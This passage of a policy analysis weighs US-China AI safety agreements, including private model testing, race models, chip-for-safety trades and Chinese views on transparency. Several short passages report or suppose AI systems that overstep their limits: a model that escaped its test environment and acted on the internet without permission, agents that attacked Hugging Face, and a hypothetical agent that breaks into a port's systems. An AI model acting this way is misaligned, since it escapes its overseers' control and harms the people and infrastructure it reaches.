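*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself encourages secrecy, whereas the older models fix in advance what each side knows. Even a government that wanted to share its position in the race might not know it precisely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to measure the American lead as an open research question.

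Finally, real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. Players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and chose it more often when they were behind.

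The second finding fits poorly with the idea that a state far behind will give up and develop safely. Neither finding is secure, because the researchers' two planned hypotheses failed and these patterns came from later exploration of the data. In the fullest analysis, the effect of race position was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for each player's first choice. All players could see their opponent's progress, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding it would have made them more careful.

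### Races in which rivals can respond

In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, players choose their precautions only once. Two governments can watch each other for years and change course, so they can use information differently.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, and suggested that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, g, which is below the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible when the best AI model gets ahead of that knowledge. Firms that pace themselves advance only as fast as safety knowledge grows.

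The strategy that sustains this restraint requires a leader to give up its whole lead, rather than the 0.3 months it lost under the threshold rule. A leader close to the safety limit slows down while the follower races until it catches up, and then both pace themselves together. In one numerical example, a leader that tries this against a rival that will never slow down earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. This small difference is enough to make restraint irrational unless the leader expects the follower to slow down in turn.

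Hidden progress makes such restraint harder. If each firm sees the other's models only after a delay of L months, a firm that cheats can build a hidden lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of safe development as a fraction of top speed. If safe development runs at half of top speed and the delay is four months, the lead is two months of progress. When the danger is low, firms race whatever the delay, and when it is very high, they can sustain restraint whatever the delay. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough.

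An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can never restart once they stop, and finds that faster detection does not always help. When detection is very slow, endless racing can sustain itself because a firm that stops gets no timely response. Faster detection makes a response more likely, but it also tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Two governments that each promised to slow down "once the other has done so" could also end up waiting for each other.

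### When does withholding results lower the risk?

Together, the models imply that knowing a rival's position raises the risk when the two sides are close, hostile to each other and convinced that a small lead will decide the race. The same knowledge lowers the risk when the gap is wide, or when a state would otherwise overestimate its rival. Hostility and the size of the gap are also central to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races. In that model, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

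These models can't show whether the United States and China are "close", because they don't measure gaps in units of time, and the measured lag of a few months varies with the ability tested. The argument for withholding results is therefore stronger in fields where the two countries are nearly level than in fields where the leader is well ahead, such as cyberattacks. Some Americans would prefer to widen the gap. Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". The models give this some support, but the company would also profit from the policies it recommends. A wide gap also calms a rival only if the rival can see it and doesn't respond by taking more risks.

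Withholding results would also hide less than it does in the theoretical models, because each government can already test the other's released AI models. A secret score would mainly conceal what unreleased models can do, and a government is most likely to imagine the worst about those, as American officials did about Soviet missiles.

In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, the information that raises risk is about capability rather than care. A state could tell its rival that it had tested a model and delayed its release, without disclosing the test score. In the race game, players who saw an opponent choose safety were more likely to do the same, which suggests, but does not prove, that such news helps. The disclosure would still imply that the model exists and that the test found a problem.

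Secrecy is less of a problem for a testing duty than for a slowdown. A government has domestic reasons to keep testing whatever its rival does. But if it slows down and its rival secretly does not, it loses ground every month, and by the time a new release exposes the cheating, the rival may have a lead it cannot close.

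## Does procedural reciprocity satisfy the leading state?

The United States wants at least four things from an AI agreement with China: to keep its lead, avoid teaching Chinese developers how to catch up, reduce accidents that could cross borders, and keep dangerous models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The table shows how far four kinds of promise, if both states kept them, would serve each aim.

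| Promise | Keep the lead | Avoid teaching China | Reduce accidents | Keep dangerous models from non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models in private | Little effect | Fully | Only if China acts on what it finds | Hardly at all |
| Exchange testing methods | Small risk | Partly, since some methods help developers too | More, if Chinese tests improve | Hardly at all |
| Warn of incidents | Little effect | Mostly, though each warning reveals something | Limits the damage | Helps only after a theft or an attack |
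| Keep humans in military decisions | Little effect | Fully | Yes, for military accidents | Not at all |

None of these promises would reduce the United States' lead by much. A month of testing before release delays both states equally if both carry it out, and a warning reveals only fragments of information. But promises that affect the leader so little may not restrain its rival much either, and Americans disagree about whether such a bargain is worth having.

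### Talking while staying ahead

Treasury Secretary Bessent has described the American lead both as the main goal and as the reason China is willing to talk. In June 2026, he said the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead, which he ranked above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He added that the Chinese would discuss AI only "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". In September, he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026).

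On this view, chip restrictions and safety talks support each other, because the restrictions preserve the lead that brings China into the talks. But the lead could also make China less willing to take part. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) observed that a party that believes it is falling behind sees safety dialogues as delaying tactics.

Bessent also wanted the United States to write the rules. In May he spoke of putting American best practices and values in place first and then rolling them out to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This goes further than procedural reciprocity, which would not require China to adopt American methods. By 10 November his language had changed. Reuters reported that he told an audience in New York he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", though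 he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

President Trump has been more hostile to cooperation. On 26 September, the day after the White House published its agreement with China, he said he "would rather not integrate" because the United States was leading by a lot. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). In April, Bessent had put the lead at only three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. On 29 September, Trump said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report published by KSL. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasted his refusal with the progress at the summit.

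The talks went on anyway, and by November Trump was speaking of minimal guardrails. This is easier to reconcile with his earlier position if he was objecting to joint control of AI and to sharing American technology. A promise to test in private involves neither, so procedural reciprocity may be one of the few kinds of agreement compatible with his remarks. An exchange of testing methods is harder to reconcile with them because it would reveal some American expertise.

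Trump's attitude to the danger itself is a more serious problem. On 26 September, he also compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" and said the United States would not be putting on brakes. A duty that each government carries out alone, without showing the results, depends heavily on whether that government thinks the work matters. American agencies could formally comply while their president told the public there was little to worry about.

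The administration is also divided. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that officials who favour a harder line on China worked to undercut closer relations in the weeks before the May summit. China cannot be sure which faction will control American policy in a year, so a procedure that an agency has already made routine may be worth more than a speech by either man.

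### The case for modest procedures

Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he accepts that the two countries will keep racing and probably cannot reach a binding agreement with real force. He instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would develop AI and reduce its risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Most of the important decisions would be domestic, and binding agreements would be a bonus.

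Sheehan gives two reasons for the two governments to talk. The first is to make AI safer in both countries by sharing news of emerging threats and ways of testing for them. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while China has four years' experience of registering and testing models under detailed regulations. The second is to let each side know roughly what precautions the other takes. Otherwise, leaders in each country are likely to assume that the other has abandoned safety to win, and to cut their own precautions.

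The first kind of exchange could conflict with the American aim of not teaching China. To test whether a model can break into networks, an evaluator might build hundreds of practice networks and a program that scores each attempt. A developer could use the same networks and scores to train a model to attack better. Sheehan acknowledges that testing for a capability can be hard to separate from building it, and suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. Nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely, but the comparison gives officials a reason to share a method for containing a runaway model and to withhold the practice networks.

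Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States and China could discuss how to organise a red team, but should not explain how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data or share the specialist biological knowledge they feed into the models. Singer also sees more Chinese interest in the subject than at the Geneva talks of 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled Anthropic's.

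Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans should not simply believe them. But a detailed conversation would help show whether the Chinese have worked on the problem, because people who haven't will struggle to explain what went wrong in early tests and what changed afterward. The Americans would gain confidence that the Chinese understood the risk, though not that they would act on it.

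MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want an exchange of best practice, and they rule out negotiation. Neither state's testing of its models would depend on the other's agreement to test, and neither would ask for anything in return. They cite Biden and Xi's Lima statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In their account, each government already wanted this, so the two leaders negotiated only when and where to say so. The first topics would be cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. Chip controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

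This kind of arrangement is hard to exploit, which is a great advantage for the leading state. The United States makes no concession that it needs China to reciprocate, so it loses little if China does nothing. Technical meetings might also survive a trade dispute more easily than a bargain would.

Safety in parallel is weaker than procedural reciprocity in one respect, because neither state has a duty to the other to test its models. That matters wherever self-interest produces too little caution. Suppose a Chinese model could cause equal damage in both countries. If the Chinese government counted only the damage at home, it would spend too little on prevention, and the American government could make the same mistake with an American model. A shared duty to test could close some of that gap, while exchanging information alone might not. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel might prove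 insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

### The hawkish case

A hawk would say that China has every reason to sign a promise of private testing, since it can get the benefits at once and decide later how much testing to do. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, set out this case in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 before arguing against it. In this view, Beijing can use long talks to delay changes it dislikes, present itself as a responsible power equal in standing to the United States, and agree to words that it understands differently. For example, when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it should be safe for users, or that China should control the technology itself and be safe from foreign threats.

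Private testing makes all three problems worse. If the two states disagreed about what "safe" meant, test results might expose the disagreement, but under a purely procedural clause nobody would see them. Hawks can also point to the two countries' 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets by hacking to help their own companies. Kimmel calls that pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent".

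In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit, Chris McGuire predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on chip exports. But according to MacCarthy and Schonander, he would like an agreement that placed some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Hawks like him object less to a deal itself than to one that leaves China's conduct unchanged.

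How much the promise would harm the United States depends on what Washington gives up for it. If the talks delayed American measures against China, the hawks would be right to count the delay as a harm. So far there is little sign of delay. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. The administration has held back from restricting Chinese open-weight models, but the Center for American Progress links that to opposition from American technology companies, not to the talks.

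Kimmel replies that the hawks' complaints are fair but do not rule out cooperation on dangers that threaten both countries. Economic officials already discuss chip controls and should continue to, while Washington can prepare its own defences on subjects where agreement is impossible, such as censorship.

To identify them, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and a second group of people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for their value and for the chance of progress. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. The sample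 was small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the results suggest that experienced negotiators see value in talking about non-state actors but doubt that the talks would achieve much.

### The case that procedures are too weak

*Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) contrasts the ceremonies of Xi's September visit with the news from AI companies. Trump invited the heads of AI companies to a state dinner with Xi, but not to negotiate safeguards. The same week, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models after one escaped its test environment and acted without permission on the internet. Anthropic reported that its newest model showed misaligned behaviour (conduct its developers did not intend) at least 1.5 per cent of the time. AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved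 unexpectedly.

Prescott thought the September agreement had very little substance. In his view, the new hotline might only mean that Bessent and Vice-Premier He had agreed to answer their phones, which Prescott compared to keeping direct messages open on social media. Prescott also repeated a report that China had not explicitly agreed to the hotline, although China's own list of results included it by then. He thinks even something as modest as a parallel understanding could reduce the risk, but complains that the two presidents did not reach one.

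The Center for American Progress asked for more. In its view, researchers trying to keep AI under control mainly lack time, and the two governments could give them some by "pacing the frontier", or moderating the speed of AI development. A safety test gives researchers more time only if someone waits for the result and acts on it.

The think tank proposed five results for the September talks: an emergency line, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to slow development, a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on how to align and control AI, and a statement by both presidents about the danger of losing control. The September agreement included the emergency line and a dialogue that could become the working group. Beforehand, the United States had reportedly suggested a different approach, asking American and Chinese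 laboratories to police themselves and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress called self-policing insufficient.

In September, Bessent gave the standard objection to a slowdown, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress replies that the two sides do not need to trust each other if both understand how bad a loss of control would be. That explains why each side might want the other to slow down, but not how it would check that the other had done so, so pacing would probably require far more openness than a private test does. House Speaker Mike Johnson has also warned that heavy regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. The public may be more receptive, since 55 per cent of respondents in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought it would be good to slow AI development.

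Publishing safety research avoids the problem of cheating. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States would benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers who used the American techniques would be less likely to lose control of their models. The United States would then be sharing content without any reciprocity, which conflicts with Trump's rule that a leader does not open up. Some alignment techniques also make a model more useful to its customers, so Sheehan's comparison of safety with capability would apply here too.

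### A private test does not stop a public release

The bargain does least to address the concern Washington has stated most often. In May, Bessent wanted best practices that would keep powerful models from non-state actors. After Shenzhen, Reuters reported him saying that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. Both concerns are about who can get hold of a model, but a testing clause governs only what happens before its release.

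Suppose a Chinese company tests a new open-weight model and finds that it is very good at breaking into computer networks. The company files the report and publishes the weights the next morning. It has kept the promise to test before release. A criminal gang can now download the model, remove its refusals and run it on its own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. The United States would learn of the danger by testing the model itself, at about the same time as the gang.

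The two governments could add a sentence: "Neither party shall allow the release of a model's weights if the model fails its test." Each state could still run the tests in private, but the same rule would burden China far more, because its developers release most of their models openly. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure on its open models as a way of holding back its industry.

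The United States would also be asking for a restriction that it has not adopted. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration encouraged open models and credited them with "geostrategic value". The Center for American Progress points out that the secret American testing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so the government currently places fewer restrictions on them than on some closed American models.

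Open models can help defenders as well as attackers. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the United Nations Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reported. Delangue's company hosts open models and profits from their popularity, but the episode still counts against any ban on them.

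Bessent's alternative is to stay ahead, which can work against cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. By July the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. If an open-weight model of similar skill appears four to seven months later, defenders have those months to fix what they can. A large bank may manage this, but a small hospital with old software may not. A lead is less useful against biological weapons because the human body cannot be patched like software.

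A procedural promise could still cover part of the problem. Each state could promise to make its developers protect the weights of unreleased models against theft, with guarded servers, limits on who may copy files and regular break-in tests by hired experts. Neither state would have to show the other its defences. The United States has the most valuable closed models, so it would have to do much of the work, but it already wants to prevent those thefts. If a developer intends to release a model's weights publicly, the promise would only delay a gang's access to them.

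### Should the United States trade chips for safety?

Washington could offer looser controls on advanced chips, which Roytburg listed among Xi's main requests in September, in return for a stricter promise. This exchange of "chips for safety" would let Chinese companies buy better American processors if China accepted stronger safety measures.

Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want chips. He argues that AI safety is a hard, changing problem, and that people make progress on it only if they have a genuine and sustained desire to solve it. A government that cooperated only to get chips would do the work half-heartedly. Singer also rejects trading chips for safety cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the two issues separate, which also means that Washington would not use safety talks to limit China's capabilities.

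The argument is especially strong when the promise is to test in private. The United States would be giving up chips, which it could not easily take back, in exchange for tests it could not see. The chips would also help Chinese laboratories catch up, which defeats the first American aim. And once China could trade safety measures for chips, it would have a reason to hold back precautions it might otherwise take for its own sake, so that it could trade them later.

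Critics could answer that many useful measures do not require enthusiasm. A factory that fits filters only to avoid a fine still pollutes less. Half-hearted researchers may never work out how to align a powerful model, but a reluctant official can still make companies secure their model weights or keep their test reports.

They could also say that Sheehan's approach offers no way to close the gap over open models. If China believes that releasing weights serves its interests, sharing best practice may not change its mind, but offering chips might. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights, so Washington could license chips in instalments and stop if a Chinese developer released a model above an agreed level of danger. The two governments would then have to agree on a test and a pass mark, which would take them well beyond procedural reciprocity.

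The main difficulty is finding a chip that is worth enough to China and safe enough for the United States to sell. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers. By the following spring, Nvidia had exported none because Beijing had not allowed its technology companies to buy them, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Trump said the Chinese wanted to develop their own chips. In November, Bessent still saw few orders for the H200, the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. An offer large enough to change China's policy on open models would therefore probably have to include a better chip, which would do more to shrink the American lead.

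## Does procedural reciprocity satisfy the trailing state?

Chinese officials and scholars have argued for four things that bear on an AI agreement with the United States: equal standing, no duty to expose weaknesses, freedom to catch up, and protection from accidents with other countries' AI, which for China mainly means American models. If each state promised only to test its own models in private, China would have to reveal very little and could keep developing at full speed. It would also have formal equality, though less equality in practice if Washington wrote the tests. The promise would protect China least from American accidents, because China would not learn what the American tests found or whether anyone acted on the results.

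### Why a weaker state might hide its limits

Chinese writers on arms control have long argued that transparency favours the strong. A research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, a foreign ministry think tank, made this argument clearly in the state-run magazine Beijing Review (2012). The fellow wrote that showing its weapons helps a strong state deter attackers but makes a weak state with few weapons easier to attack.

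Suppose a weak state has 20 missiles, and an enemy's first strike would destroy 90% of the missiles it targets. If the enemy knows where all 20 are, two will survive on average. If it knows where only ten are, 11 will survive, which may be enough to deter the attack. A strong state with 1,000 missiles would still have 100 left even if the enemy could find every one, so it can be open about their locations without much risk.

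The fellow also cited a story from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, in which a prime minister saves himself by fooling a stronger enemy into thinking that an empty fortress hides an ambush. The fellow concluded that strong and weak states should not have to meet the same standard of transparency. This is an argument against requiring both sides to disclose the same things, but it is a much weaker argument against requiring both to run the same tests if neither has to show the results.

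Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, collected similar statements. In 2009, Lu Yin of China's National Defense University said that transparency helps strong countries deter others, and that they use it to pressure weak ones.

### Openness about intentions

China has been more open about what it intends to do with its nuclear weapons than about how many it has. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use them first. In the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office argued that openness about intentions and policies is currently the most useful kind, and that each country should practise it voluntarily, in a way that suits its conditions. It added that nuclear states differ too much for any one risk-reduction measure to suit them all.

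China previously thought many of these measures harmful. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, China reasoned that because it had already promised not to strike first, most measures would only make its ability to strike back less secure. In 2020, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, told a Russian newspaper that "hostile policies" in Washington obliged China to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal, Lo reported in the South China Morning Post.

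China does disclose some of its military activity. It has agreed with Russia that each will notify the other of missile launches, and in September 2024 it told several countries that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Li (2016) thought China had become more open about nuclear policy but needed to organise its disclosures more systematically. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, describes China as embracing transparency selectively and on its own terms.

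The obvious objection is that a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build hundreds of missiles, so a rival has good reason to ask about the missiles. A rival has good reason to ask about AI capabilities too, because even a sincere statement that China will keep its models under control shows little about whether its engineers can do so.

China's view of transparency has also changed as it has grown stronger. Kardon noted that the army showed 52 new weapons systems at a parade in 2009 and a state newspaper ran the headline "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence" in 2010. He expected more openness as Chinese forces improved, though he thought much of it was pageantry. By the same logic, China might become more willing to share AI test results as the technological gap narrows.

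### Does the argument apply to AI?

Disclosing that a test exists and how it works is close to what Chinese writers call openness about policy, while disclosing its findings reveals capabilities. Procedural reciprocity therefore requires the kind of openness that China already prefers.

But exposure poses a different danger for models than for missiles. Knowing a missile's location helps an enemy destroy it, while knowing a model's test score could help American officials decide what to restrict. If Chinese models did badly at tasks that need a lot of computing power, that would suggest that chip controls were working and that tighter ones might work better.

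A safety failure could also give a rival grounds for a ban. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes signs of this in both countries. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. A government that disclosed its models' weaknesses would give its rival evidence to justify further restrictions.

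China also has less to hide in AI than in nuclear weapons, because American agencies can already download and test most of its best models. Private testing would mainly protect unreleased models, military systems and details of how much computing power Chinese laboratories have.

### Who writes the test?

China's foreign ministry called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" when it announced the dialogue in May, Xinhua reported. An agreement that gives both the same duties supports that description. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants, went further, claiming that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer competitor in AI for the first time. That claim reads a great deal into remarks by Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had also called the Chinese "substantially behind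 us". But it shows that a trailing state can gain status from a symmetrical agreement, even one that does little else.

Equal wording gives the trailing state less status if the other side supplies the definitions. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, argues that the United States is using its technical lead to gain power over the rules through its model-evaluation systems, standards bodies and alliances. Cai Cuihong, a Fudan scholar whose first principle of cooperation is reciprocity, wrote that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

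According to her essay, China could support exchanges on testing methods, shared terms for risks and evaluation formats that work in both countries. It could not treat one country's test results as an international standard, or let outsiders use safety checks as an excuse to inspect a model's weights, training data or engineering details. Private testing fully meets the second condition, but the first would still matter if an American agency tested a Chinese model by its own methods and announced that the model had failed.

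Two states can use a compatible reporting format without running identical tests. Each could build its own practice networks for testing a model's skill at hacking, then record the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the pass mark on the same form. Experts could compare the two methods without either side adopting the other's. Former officials and experts from both countries discussed this idea in Beijing in October 2025, at the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). They thought compatible methods could be a realistic near-term goal, unlike uniform standards. They also noted that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", so the two governments might fill in the same form with different dangers in mind.

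### Chinese positions in 2026

| Speaker | Role | Official? | Main position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | President | Yes | AI must always stay under human control |
| Xie Feng | Ambassador to the United States | Yes | Check the brakes first, and do not wall off technology |
| Cai Cuihong | Scholar, Fudan University | No | Exchange methods, but not under American-defined frameworks |
| Xiao Qian | Scholar, Tsinghua University | No | Start with narrow technical exchanges and contact points |
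| Sun Chenghao | Scholar, Tsinghua University | No | Agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command |

According to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the scholars' views are not official policy, though they help shape the debate in China. The official statements are vaguer. Xi's remarks in September showed some openness to setting boundaries, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026), but he did not say what the boundaries would be. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he had called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which each state could adopt by itself.

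Ambassador Xie said before the May summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to the newsletter. The metaphor suits private testing, since a driver can check the brakes alone, but it doesn't settle whether one country may observe the other's tests. Zhao (2026) reported in *Envoy* that Xie also told Newsweek the world did not want an AI "Iron Curtain" or attempts at "technological enclosure". Xie was therefore asking for cooperation on safety while objecting to American restrictions.

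Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework unrealistic and wanted to begin where interests clearly overlap. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she proposed joint discussions on safety testing and better communication about major incidents. Her September article added regular meetings of a technical working group, a list of infrastructure to protect, and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

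The September article also criticises both governments. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat. Beijing asks for technical talks but has not published a clear agenda, so the United States has proposed many of the topics. This criticism of Beijing is notable because Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre. It suggests that China could have more say in the rules by publishing its own draft.

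Xiao advised both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. But in November the United States tightened chip controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The leaders still discussed AI, so a new restriction does not always end high-level contact. Restrictions may do more harm to exchanges between scientists, who need visas, funding and permission to attend.

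Sun Chenghao wants to build on the 2024 statement about human control over nuclear weapons. He would bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree which uses are unacceptable. Such a red line goes beyond a duty to follow a procedure because it limits what a state may do. Like the 2024 statement, it would still suit a trailing state, which could comply without having a frontier model.

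### Would China agree to slow down?

China's reaction to American calls for slower AI development shows how much it values the freedom to catch up. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) traces the reaction to a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei proposed slowing the development of new models, but wrote that the American lead over China would limit how far the United States could slow down. He also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train models on American models' outputs.

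China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the same newspaper, reported that Chinese experts saw no real difference between American supporters and opponents of a slowdown because, in the experts' view, both wanted to contain China.

Sheehan and Zhuang think these reactions were mostly about how Amodei discussed China. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also said safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not respond. This comparison supports their reading, though Amodei's essay was also a more detailed proposal and harder to ignore.

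Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism outside the government about Amodei's motives and whether a slowdown could work, but not outright rejection. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response. These conversations are useful evidence of what policy experts think, but much weaker evidence of what Xi would sign.

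Other Chinese experts are firmly opposed. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back.

A promise to test in private is compatible with Gao's position as long as engineers can keep working during the tests. Any slowdown would conflict with his position, and some terms could make it worse for China. If both states slowed down on the same date, for example, China would need longer to reach the current American level. The September summit avoided this problem because neither side agreed to slow anything down (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

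### Protection from American accidents

China has a strong interest in how carefully American companies test their models, because the most capable models are American and an accident with one could reach Chinese networks. In an interview on Tsinghua University's website, the policy scholar Xue Lan said that if one country is not safe, "all of us are not safe". Xiao adds that a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate.

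Suppose an American developer tests a new agent, finds that it sometimes escapes its test environment, and keeps the report private. The agent later breaks into a Chinese port's computers and stops the cranes. The developer has kept its promise to test, but that promise has not protected the port. Chinese officials would not know that the developer had already seen the problem.

The promise could still help China indirectly, because the same wording could require a larger legal change from the United States. The United States would need a new law to impose a firm duty to test every frontier model, while China could build on its existing compulsory assessments.

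China would also need a warning when something goes wrong, and a private test report cannot provide one. A duty to warn the other country whenever an AI system endangers its people would protect the port better than a testing clause, as long as someone noticed the attack in time. The September agreement created a channel for such warnings, but neither government has published any requirement to use it.

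### The case that equal form is not enough

A Chinese critic could object that the two states would have the same duties but very different means of developing AI. American chip controls would remain in place even if China tested its models. The Fudan researchers call chips the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity about an AI dialogue.

Even an American decision to sell chips can leave China in a subordinate position. According to the Fudan article, Washington approved the sale of up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips to each of about ten Chinese companies, or roughly 750,000 in all. American rules require sellers to pay the US government a share of the revenue and send the chips through the United States for testing. China fears that someone could tamper with them there or install a backdoor. The researchers think China is unlikely to accept this "conditional approval"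 as a substitute for fair access to the market.

One reply is that refusing to test would not bring China more chips. If testing prevents accidents in China, it is worth doing even under export controls. A critic could answer that signing would make the controls look more respectable, because Washington could point to a friendly agreement while tightening them. China could partly address this concern by stating in the agreement that neither side endorses the other's trade restrictions.

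The leader's methods could also become the standard even if no clause required it. Suppose each state may choose its own tests, but the American ones are older, better known and available in English. Companies and governments in other countries might start asking for them, and Chinese developers would then have to pass American tests to sell their models abroad. Bessent's hope of spreading American practices and values around the world gives China some reason to suspect that this is the aim.

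But the United States may not keep its lead in testing. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that future breakthroughs in testing and safety could just as well come from China, whose researchers have been inventive with much less computing power. A procedural clause would leave those researchers free to develop rival methods. Publishing the methods would give them a better chance of influencing other countries, but it would require China to be more open than the clause demanded.

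The most serious complaint is that rules can make a temporary gap last. Suppose the two states banned every new model at least as dangerous as the most dangerous one already in use. The United States could keep that model, while China could not build its equal. The rule would be the same for both states, but it would preserve the United States' lead. The State Council's white paper makes a related complaint about countries that restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of non-proliferation.

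That complaint is a strong objection to equal limits but a weak one to private testing, which does not stop a follower from building anything. The danger would return if the parties later added a penalty for failing the test and only the leader's older models had been exempt from it. Requiring both governments to renew the agreement every two years would let China leave if the duties grew in this way. It would also let the United States leave, so China could not rely on long-term protection from American accidents.

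### What could China ask for instead?

| Request | What China would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety methods | Better tests without having to invent them | Some methods also help developers improve their models |
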